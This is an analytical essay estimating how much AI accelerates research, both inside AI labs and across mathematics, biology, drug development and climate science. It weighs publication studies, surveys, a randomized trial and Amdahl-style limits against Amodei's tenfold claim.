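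Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They rightly count this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it also makes a hidden multiplier more likely. If ideas are getting harder to find, then without AI the trend should have bent downward or required even faster growth in spending. Naam's flat trend is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet produced a runaway acceleration across the industry, but it can't show that AI contributes little.

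The flat public trend and METR's doubling at Anthropic could also both be accurate, because they track different sets of models. The public index follows the best released model from any company, while METR followed one company and included models that nobody outside it has used. A company catching up with its rivals can improve twice as fast as before without advancing the frontier. METR's 1.4x figure for all developers' models is closer to the public trend. If the acceleration at Anthropic is real and lasts, it should appear in the public index as the company releases these models.

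### Whether the loop sustains itself

A laboratory can move faster because of AI without the speedup feeding on itself. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for the point at which it would. They start from a standard model of innovation, in which researchers raise algorithmic efficiency, and the level already reached affects how hard the next improvement is. AI adds a second loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. An elasticity measures how strong each link is, as the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself, with staff and compute held fixed, if:

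direct effect of efficiency on new improvements + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new improvements) > 1

In an invented example, 1% more efficient algorithms lead directly to 0.4% more new improvement, so the direct effect is 0.4. If the same 1% also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI yields 1% more improvement, the second loop contributes 0.5. The sum is 0.9, so the growth rate falls toward zero over time. If 1% more capable AI instead yielded 1.4% more improvement, the second loop would contribute 0.7, the sum would be 1.1, and growth would speed up. A sum above 1 doesn't guarantee endless acceleration, because these effects can weaken when people, data or chips run short.

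Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close the real loop is to sustaining itself. They calculate that it does so if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Each point in effect takes about 15% more research than the one before, and the improvement in AI from the previous point has to make up the difference. From reported gains among engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain itself, but they think it is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

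The gains compound, so the gap between 9% and 15% a point widens with each point. Over 16 points, roughly a year of progress, a gain of 9% a point multiplies productivity by about 4, and a gain of 15% multiplies it by more than 9.

The 9% depends on what engineers report, so it is probably too high. It assumes that 16 points brought the 4x gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. If the same 16 points brought only the 1.55x that Greenblatt guessed, the gain would be 2.8% per point, and the loop would have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. That factor of five is at the low end of Naam's range, so disagreement about present uplift could by itself explain why his estimate is so much more pessimistic.

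Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI could become very good at improving algorithms and at the benchmarks used to test them, while its value in the rest of the economy grows much more slowly. METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with a mostly narrow acceleration.

### Separating AI from computing power

To separate the causes of an acceleration, one can begin by subtracting what compute explains. If a third of progress used to come from larger training runs and two thirds from software, as Greenblatt assumes, then:

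software acceleration = (observed acceleration − 1/3 × acceleration in compute growth) / (2/3)

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster at Anthropic, so the multiplier for compute growth is 1. An observed acceleration of 1.9x then means that software progress became 2.35x as fast. For compute alone to explain the 1.9x, its growth would have had to become 3.7x as fast. If training compute had been tripling each year, it would have had to start growing almost sixtyfold a year.

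Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was only one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. A company can train one model on far more chips than usual and then return to the old trend. The later models in METR's data make this explanation less likely, although their training compute isn't public.

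More staff, more chips for experiments and better data can also speed up software progress, so it doesn't measure AI's contribution alone. Steady growth in these inputs is already part of the earlier pace, so they could explain an acceleration only if they grew faster than before. METR had data on headcount, compute in each research area and which staff had produced which advances, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of these data. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident.

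Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would most like companies to publish, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each laboratory. By one measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. A yearly series from inside a company would show whether that rate is rising. They also ask companies to report how they divide their research budgets among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

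OpenAI took a small step in this direction in November 2026, according to thezvi in *AI #196*, when it published how the perplexity of its models after their first stage of training has improved over time and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is harder to misread than a survey, but it also improves when a company uses more chips. It would show how fast the software is improving only if combined with the compute used for each model. Working out how much of that improvement came from AI and how much from human researchers would still require the budget and staffing figures that companies keep private.

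## Measured effects on scientists outside software

In most other sciences, published papers are the easiest output to count. Publication records cover millions of scientists over decades, so they provide most of the evidence on whether AI changes what scientists produce. Randomized trials are rare, and the rest of the evidence comes from surveys and individual reports.

### Papers by scientists who use AI

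*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts (F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect), and it identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total. Most of these used older kinds of machine learning rather than chatbots.

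Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't. But papers that used AI covered, as a group, a 4.6% narrower range of topics than papers that didn't, and papers that cited the same AI work cited one another 22% less often. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards established problems with plentiful data.

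The study's figure of 3.02 is not a speedup multiplier, because the study counts people as AI users if they have published an AI paper, and people who write more papers have more chances to do so. Suppose 1,000 scientists write five papers each, another 1,000 write 50 each, and every paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI. About 37 people in the first group and 314 in the second will have an AI paper. These AI users average 45 papers and everyone else averages 24, a ratio of 1.9x, even though AI has no effect on output in this example.

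Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers and still found a gap. This removes some differences between the scientists, but not those that appear later in their careers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused the gains.

### Language models and manuscript output

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied newer tools in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts and compared its word choice with that of the originals. They treated the month of an author's first abstract flagged as AI-assisted as the date of adoption, then compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had no flagged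 abstracts.

Output after adoption was 36% higher on arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), 53% higher on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% higher on SSRN (social sciences). The gains ranged from 24% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. This gap fits the idea that language models mainly saved time on writing in English.

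The method of dating adoption probably makes these figures too high. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that the months before an author's first flagged paper can't contain a flagged paper, so they tend to be months with few papers. When output returns to normal, it looks like a gain. If a detector flags papers at random and output varies only by chance, then in a simple model:

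apparent gain = 1 / (1 − share of papers flagged)

A detector that flags 20% of papers would show a gain of 1.25x even if nothing had changed. Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis with flags unrelated to AI and found gains about as large as those with a real detector.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that this error is real but explains only part of the increase. The table converts both sides' arXiv results into percentages.

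| Analysis | Change in papers |
| --- | --- |
| Original estimate | +36% |
| Renault and colleagues' replication | +43% |
| Flags on random papers | +35% |
| Flags on abstracts with the words "data", "paper" or "find" | +45% |
| AI detector applied to the years before ChatGPT | +12% |
| Reply: gain beyond that from random flags at the detector's own rate | +13% to +20% |
| Reply: adopters' output in early 2024 against early 2022 | +17% to +25% |
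| Reply: control group that includes later adopters | +7% |

The random flags marked 10% to 30% of papers, while the detector marked 14.7% at its usual threshold. At 14.7%, the formula gives an apparent gain of 17%, about half of the original 36%. The 7% estimate is deliberately cautious, because later adopters in the control group may also gain from AI. A gain of 7% to 25% is therefore more defensible than 36%. AI may not have caused even this gain, since authors could start using language models when they are already busy.

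### The jump in preprints in 2026

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted arXiv submissions rather than using AI detectors. Submissions without a computer science listing grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, close to arXiv's long-term rate. From December 2025 to September 2026, they were 17% above that trend. The rise began soon after companies released models that can work alone on long tasks.

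The steady growth before then doesn't rule out a small gain for individual authors. If a fifth of authors used language models and each wrote 15% more papers, the total would rise by only 3%, which is easy to miss. But the steady growth raises doubts about the table's comparison between early 2022 and early 2024. Growth of 8% a year adds up to 17% over two years, the same as the lower estimate, though new authors presumably supplied part of that growth.

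Mathematics changed most. Submissions went from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, an increase of 2.08x. Contaldi's figures break this down into three factors:

2.08 ≈ 1.64 (more authors) × 1.14 (more papers per author) × 1.11 (fewer authors per paper)

He concludes that most of the rise came from more authors rather than from a few very prolific ones. But counts for a single month can't distinguish new authors from existing authors who publish more often. If every mathematician went from one paper a year to two, nearly twice as many would appear in a given month, while papers per author in that month would hardly change.

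The number of single-author papers also rose between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics. In quantitative biology it rose by 44%, although the field's total output fell by 3%. Researchers may now use AI for work that once needed a collaborator, but submission records don't show how the papers were produced.

The timing makes AI a plausible cause, but the pattern across fields is harder to interpret. In one survey, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular coding agent, yet their output rose most. Contaldi suggests that AI's ability to do a field's central work matters more than how many people use a particular product. Mathematicians may also prefer other AI tools, such as chatbots, which the survey figure doesn't cover.

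### Why more papers may not mean more progress

A team that splits one finding into two short papers doubles its paper count without learning anything more. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that AI-modified text was more common in shorter papers, in crowded research areas and among first authors who post preprints often. Authors who use AI therefore already differ from other authors in ways that affect how many papers they write.

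Quality is also hard to judge from the writing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of appearing in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers can no longer treat sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work, though the finding doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. References have become less reliable too. The Next Web reports that one in 277 papers contained a fabricated reference in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

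Every additional paper also takes up other scientists' time. Reviewers are mostly unpaid researchers, so if their colleagues write faster, they have less time for their own work. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. Submissions per weekday didn't fall in the first three weeks. If the limit eventually reduces submissions, paper counts will become an even less direct measure of what AI lets scientists produce.

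### A randomized trial with laboratory novices

Random assignment avoids the bias that can arise when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently on five biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

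The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference well within the range of chance. Because so few succeeded, Hong and colleagues later ran an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

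The 1.42x is a ratio of success rates, not speeds. If 20% of people would complete a task without AI, about 28% would complete it with AI. The interval includes both a moderate drop in the success rate and more than a doubling of it.

The trial also can't show how much AI helps trained scientists, who already have the skills these participants were trying to learn. Hong and colleagues write that earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work are rare, and were either short or had at most ten participants. Measurements of how AI affects experimental science are therefore much weaker than those for programming.

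### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics PhD student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that seemed to fill this gap for about six months. He claimed to have studied an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper reported that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

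*Nature* covered these results, and Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to the paper. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research itself. It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the paper had acknowledged, said that nobody should rely on its findings. Citing student privacy laws, MIT did not disclose the outcome of its review or explain what was wrong with the data.

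The paper had appeared to show that AI's benefits in a physical science extend from discovery to patents and products. No comparable evidence now supports that claim. AI may still help materials scientists, but the 44%, 39% and 17% figures are not evidence that it does, and any forecast that uses them needs other evidence.

### Scientists' reports of time saved

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. If scientists now do in 40 hours what used to take 47, the speedup is 47 / 40, or about 1.18x.

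Checking AI's output may lower this figure. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saving on checks. If people didn't subtract that time when reporting their savings, losing a quarter of the saving would reduce the speedup to 1.13x. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

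Academics who use ChatGPT report larger gains on individual tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average user's scientific messages. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports an accompanying survey of 251 scientists. They thought ChatGPT made their research tasks nearly twice as fast and research programming almost three times as fast, though about 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers.

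The two surveys are easy to reconcile. A scientist who uses AI to do 14 hours of work in seven saves seven hours a week, even if the other 33 hours of work go no faster. Scientists spend much of that remaining time on work where AI helps less, such as laboratory experiments. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents, 21% in research analysis and only 1% in the wet lab.

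Individual scientists sometimes report much larger savings. Contaldi had Claude Opus 5.5 collect the data, run the analysis and write the first draft of his arXiv paper. The draft took 3.75 hours and about 60 interactions, and he estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a working week. With a 40-hour week, that is a speedup of nearly 11x. But the paper is dated five days after he began, and the 3.75 hours exclude any checking and revision after the first draft. He also describes the project as an experiment in using AI, so he might not have spent a week on it otherwise.

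Other reports are less precise. In July 2026, Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* described the experiences of scientists with early access to the Anthropic research tool. Stephen Francis, who studies brain cancer at the University of California, San Francisco, said it helped his team work through possible analyses much faster, including those that led nowhere. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute said it produced literature reviews far more quickly than people could, but his team had to check them carefully for mistakes.

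The developers of AI tools make bolder claims. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, which did in hours the reading, hypothesis-building and data interpretation that would normally take a team weeks or months. OpenAI has claimed that AI cut a protein design project from years to months, but TechRadar's *OpenAI really wants you to use ChatGPT as a research collaborator* cautions that independent validation of the company's case studies is limited.

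A single case can show that a large speedup is possible on one task, but not how common it is. Suppose 100 scientists try a tool on an analysis that takes ten hours by hand. Five of them finish in one hour, and the other 95 take eleven because they have to correct the tool's mistakes. The average time rises by 5%, to 10.5 hours. Yet five scientists can truthfully report a 10x speedup, and they are the ones most likely to write about it. Case reports would be more informative if scientists chose the task and estimated its length before starting, as the developers in METR's study did, and published the attempts that failed.

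## How far different sciences could be sped up

A tenfold speedup on one analysis can transform a project that consists mostly of analysis, but it barely affects one that spends years waiting for patients' results. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, express this with a form of Amdahl's law:

project time = compressible time / acceleration factor + fixed time

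Fixed time is time set by biology, such as how long a tumour takes to grow. One example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work, such as planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which are fixed. The assumptions are that current AI and robots could double the speed of everything except the fixed time, and that far more advanced systems could make mental work 100x and laboratory work 25x as fast.

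| Scenario | Mental work | Compressible laboratory work | Fixed time | Total | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 24 months | 9 months | 3 months | 36 months | 1x |
| Current AI | 12 months | 4.5 months | 3 months | 19.5 months | 1.8x |
| Advanced AI | 0.2 months | 0.4 months | 3 months | 3.6 months | 10x |

Even infinitely fast AI could not achieve more than a 12x speedup, because three months would remain. If all 12 months of laboratory work were fixed, the maximum speedup would be 3x.

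The acceleration factors come from 20 speedups reported in 16 publications, and Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that the large ones often describe ideal conditions or small parts of a project. The model also counts ethics approval and publication as mental work that AI could make 100x as fast. But ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and journal publication typically comes 199 days after the preprint. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. If ethics approval still takes 50 days and publication 199, the project takes 11.7 months in the advanced scenario, and the multiplier drops from 10x to 3.1x. Other scientists can read the preprint in the meantime, so the wait for publication affects the field less than the project.

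Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which had lasted six years on average. Seven thought 25x was too high for carrying out experiments, and seven thought 100x was too high for generating hypotheses. Several found 100x plausible for ethics approval, writing or publication. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. Eight opinions about a hypothetical technology can't establish a multiplier, but they cast doubt on the 10x scenario.

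### Five kinds of science

The formula doesn't specify how much time is really fixed. That depends on whether simulation can replace an experiment, how easily scientists can check a result, and whether they have the data and equipment they need.

| Field | Examples of durations | What AI can shorten | What stays slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Journal publication: 91 to 639 days (all fields) | Finding, writing and checking proofs | Other people's understanding and review |
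| Machine learning | Engineering task: about 8 hours; training a new model: months | Coding, analysis, small experiments | Large training runs |
| Molecular biology | DNA cloning: up to a week; standard gene-activity analysis: 10 to 12 hours | Design and analysis | Cell growth and repeated experiments |
| Drug development | Discovery: 4.5 years; clinical trials: 6.5 years | Discovery | Trials and approval |
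| Climate science | 1,000 simulated years: about 83 days with older models | Simulation | Observation in real time |

Mathematics could probably be sped up the most because a proof needs no physical experiment. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects mathematics and software to benefit especially from AI for this reason. Checking a proof can also take little work once someone has translated it into a formal language, because a computer can then verify every step. The publication times in the table come from Hebenstreit and colleagues and aren't specific to mathematics. A mathematician can build on a verified proof before a journal accepts it, but people still need time to understand the proof and decide whether it matters.

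Machine learning also happens entirely on computers, but its experiments need scarce chips. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated system that explored computer science ideas in about 15 minutes each. Small experiments like these produce results quickly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improves a model's performance.

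In molecular biology, the rate at which cells grow limits how fast many experiments can go. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that *E. coli* bacteria divide about every 20 minutes and human cells about once a day. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 divisions, which is under seven hours for *E. coli* and almost three weeks for human cells. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that AI can already do a gene-activity analysis in about five minutes instead of 10 to 12 hours. But if the analysis follows a week of cloning, this 120x speedup makes the whole experiment only about 1.07x as fast.

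Some of this waiting is avoidable. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or finding ways to copy DNA without living cells. A more ambitious idea is a "virtual cell", a simulation accurate enough to replace many experiments. To build one, biologists would first need much better measurements of real cells. They still can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

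AI can greatly speed up climate simulations, but this helps little when a study must wait years for new measurements. According to Stanford HAI's *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center*, an AI model called Samudra simulates 1,000 years of climate a day, compared with 12 for earlier models. That is an 83x speedup, though the same article describes Samudra as 1,000 times faster at predicting ocean states. Suppose a study needs 1,200 simulated years and then ten years of new ocean measurements. Samudra cuts the simulation from 100 days to about one, but the whole study becomes only 1.03x as fast. If the measurements already exist, the gain could be close to 83x.

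Sciences that depend on large instruments have a similar problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei points out that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so superhuman intelligence might not help them much, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs so far have come in fields with strong data infrastructure, including some areas of physics. AI can learn from good archives of past experiments, but it can't get from them the results of experiments that aren't yet possible.

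### Drug development in numbers

Drug companies record how long each stage takes, so the effect of faster discovery is easier to calculate here than in most fields. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives the following averages, originally from a 2010 study by Paul and colleagues.

| Stage | Time now | Time with discovery 10x as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | 4.5 years | 0.45 years |
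| Preclinical testing | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase I trials (safety and dose) | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Phase II trials (early evidence that the drug works) | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Phase III trials (large confirming trials) | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Total | 13.5 years | 9.45 years |

Making discovery 10x as fast would cut the time to develop a drug from 13.5 years to 9.45, an overall speedup of 1.43x. Instant discovery would give 1.5x. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that reported finding a drug candidate for a lung disease in 18 months instead of at least five or six years, a speedup of more than 3x. If all discovery became 3x as fast, a drug would take 10.5 years, an overall speedup of 1.29x, which is most of the gain possible from faster discovery.

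The trial times are reasonably well established. The last four stages in the table add up to eight years, and *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) reports another estimate of 96.8 months, or 8.1 years, from the first human trial to approval.

Years per drug is only one measure of progress. Another is the number of new drugs approved each year, which depends on how many candidates enter trials and how many succeed. Paul and colleagues put the success rates at 54% in Phase I, 34% in Phase II, 70% in Phase III and 91% after submission. Multiplying these gives 11.7 approvals per 100 candidates. Suppose 100 candidates enter trials each year and AI finds better ones, doubling the Phase II success rate to 68%.

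| Scenario | Years per drug | Candidates entering trials a year | Approvals a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 13.5 | 100 | 11.7 |
| Discovery 10x as fast | 9.45 | 100 | 11.7 |
| Phase II success also doubles | 9.45 | 100 | 23.4 |
| Twice as many candidates as well | 9.45 | 200 | 46.8 |

Faster discovery alone brings each drug to patients about four years earlier, but it doesn't permanently raise the number of approvals unless companies also start more trials. Better candidates double approvals without making any single drug arrive sooner. In the last row, AI has raised approvals 4x, while the speedup in years per drug is still 1.43x.

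Doubling the Phase II success rate sends about 37 drugs a year into Phase III instead of 18. If there are only enough money, hospitals and willing patients for 18 Phase III trials a year, approvals stay at 11.7 a year, though companies can run fewer early trials to reach that number. To raise approvals without more Phase III trials, AI would have to reduce failures in Phase III.

If no candidate failed, approvals per candidate would rise 8.5x (100 / 11.7). That ceiling depends heavily on the data. Kimmitt and Vieira also report an overall success rate of 13.8% from one study, which would lower the ceiling to 7.2x. The stage-by-stage success rates in another study multiply to about 2%, which would raise it to roughly 50x.

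The gain per dollar would also be different. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75% of drug development costs to failures, so eliminating them would yield 4x as many drugs for the same money. The review also describes Eroom's law, the observation that the number of new drugs per billion dollars has halved roughly every nine years since 1950. If that trend continued, AI would have to double the number of drugs per dollar every nine years just to offset the decline.

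### Amodei's tenfold claim

In his essay, Amodei predicts a much larger acceleration. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He expects such AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, a multiplier of about 10x.

He argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of progress in biology. A few people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than waiting for experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many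 of them at once.

The claim concerns the rate of discovery, not the length of a project. If these tools directly account for half of progress, and the other half continued at its old pace, making them arrive 10x as fast would make overall progress only 5.5x as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Amodei gets to 10x because he thinks most of the other half follows from the tools.

He lists five limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments must follow others. But he expects AI to find ways around many limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

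Clinical trials are a hard test of the claim. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. He points out that COVID vaccines were approved in nine months, and thinks about a year is realistic for very effective drugs. The drug calculation in the table therefore counts trials and approval together as one year.

| What changes | Years per drug | Speedup |
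| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery 10x as fast | 9.45 | 1.43x |
| Trials and approval take one year | 6.5 | 2.1x |
| Both | 2.45 | 5.5x |
| Both, and preclinical testing 10x as fast | 1.55 | 8.7x |

A speedup near 10x for individual drugs therefore requires much shorter trials, however good AI becomes at discovery.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, disputes the one-year trial, arguing that Amodei confuses how often trials succeed with how long they take. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 84% of Phase III trials, compared with an average of 58%, partly because tests in rats predict their effects unusually well. But those trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. The trials cost $500 million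 to $1 billion each, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

Amodei's partial answer is that more effective drugs could make many trials smaller. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many participants to demonstrate it. But a smaller trial still can't show in one year whether a drug prevents harm that takes ten years to appear. For slow diseases, the solution might be a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts the later outcome. Teslo thinks AI could help find these, but notes that getting bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, mainly because of scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process.

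In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei acknowledges that the regulatory pipeline typically takes seven to eight years and warns that AI could overload it unless it is reformed. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions instead of some animal tests and control groups. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that developers should test the models behind such predictions against real patients' outcomes, not only against other models. Such testing would make the predictions more trustworthy, but it would take years for diseases that progress slowly.

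### Biologists, economists and the replies

Biologists object that thinking is rarely the bottleneck in research. Blekhman notes that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take up only 5% of a project's time, speeding them up barely shortens the project. This is a good argument about today's tools, but Amodei means AI that would also design and direct the experiments.

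Blekhman also describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It did this by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. He takes this as evidence that AI wasn't the bottleneck. The example also suggests that much of the usual delay comes from how laboratories organise their work, and that enough money and planning can remove that delay.

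The economists' objection is that faster science may lag behind capable AI. In 1987, Robert Solow observed that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity gains came only in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised their work, and Blekhman expects science to take at least as long. This history is a reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't show how large the eventual speedup will be.

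Those who expect a large speedup reply that AI can change how many experiments researchers need and how many they run at once. A project's duration is roughly:

time = rounds of experiments × (thinking time per round + experiment time per round)

A project with eight rounds, each needing a month of thinking and a month of experiments, takes 16 months. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project takes eight months, a 2x speedup. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to need only four rounds, the project takes four months, a 4x speedup, even though each round of experiments still takes a month. Running experiments in parallel can also reduce the number of rounds, if researchers can test different guesses together.

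Robots make this easier, but their reported speedups often measure how many experiments they run. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40x as many as a person could have done at half a day each. It handled 16 samples at a time, so if it ran around the clock with every place full, each experiment still took about four and a half hours. The system would help greatly in testing hundreds of known options, but much less when each result determines the next experiment.

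Automated laboratories also struggle with unexpected problems. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, chief executive of FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. Rodriques thinks people will stay closely involved until a robot can notice something like an oily film that shouldn't be there.

Other critics think Amodei's estimate is too low. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will stop improving soon after it surpasses the best humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that we are more likely than not to see a century of technological progress, or far more, in a decade. Its simple model requires about 1,000 times as much research effort from AI, and the paper raises this to 10,000 times to allow for physical experiments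 and equipment.

That allowance assumes that extra thinking can make up for slow experiments. But in the model of Hebenstreit and colleagues, no amount of thinking speeds up the three-year project by more than 12x. Better choices and new methods can remove some waiting, as the optimists argue, but nobody has measured how much. The amount probably differs between chemistry, where a robot can try hundreds of mixtures in a week, and research on ageing, where outcomes take decades to appear.

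### Why a single figure for all science misleads

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) predicts that AI assistants will eventually raise productivity within scientific tasks by 10–20% in many fields, based on early studies of programmers. It also expects software engineering to have changed dramatically by 2030, but few if any drugs approved by then to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025. An average speedup across science therefore depends on how the fields are weighted.

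Suppose AI makes computational fields 5x as fast, laboratory fields 1.5x and fields that need long observation 1.05x. These speedups and the weights below are invented.

| Weighted by | Computational | Laboratory | Long observation | Average multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers published | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.8x |
| Research spending | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.7x |
| Value for treating chronic disease | 5% | 35% | 60% | 1.4x |

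These averages are all correct, but someone hoping for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease would learn little from the first. Even "biology" may be too broad. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Charting AI's Role in Scientific Discovery* describes structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules, as a relatively mature field for AI, with demonstrated impact. Neurodegenerative diseases still have few effective therapies, despite progress with AI in related fields.

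Averages also assume that fields advance side by side. If a treatment instead needs all three kinds of research one after another, and each would take the same time without the speedups, the slower stages limit the overall speedup. The simple average of 5x, 1.5x and 1.05x is 2.5x, but the treatment would arrive only 1.65x as fast.

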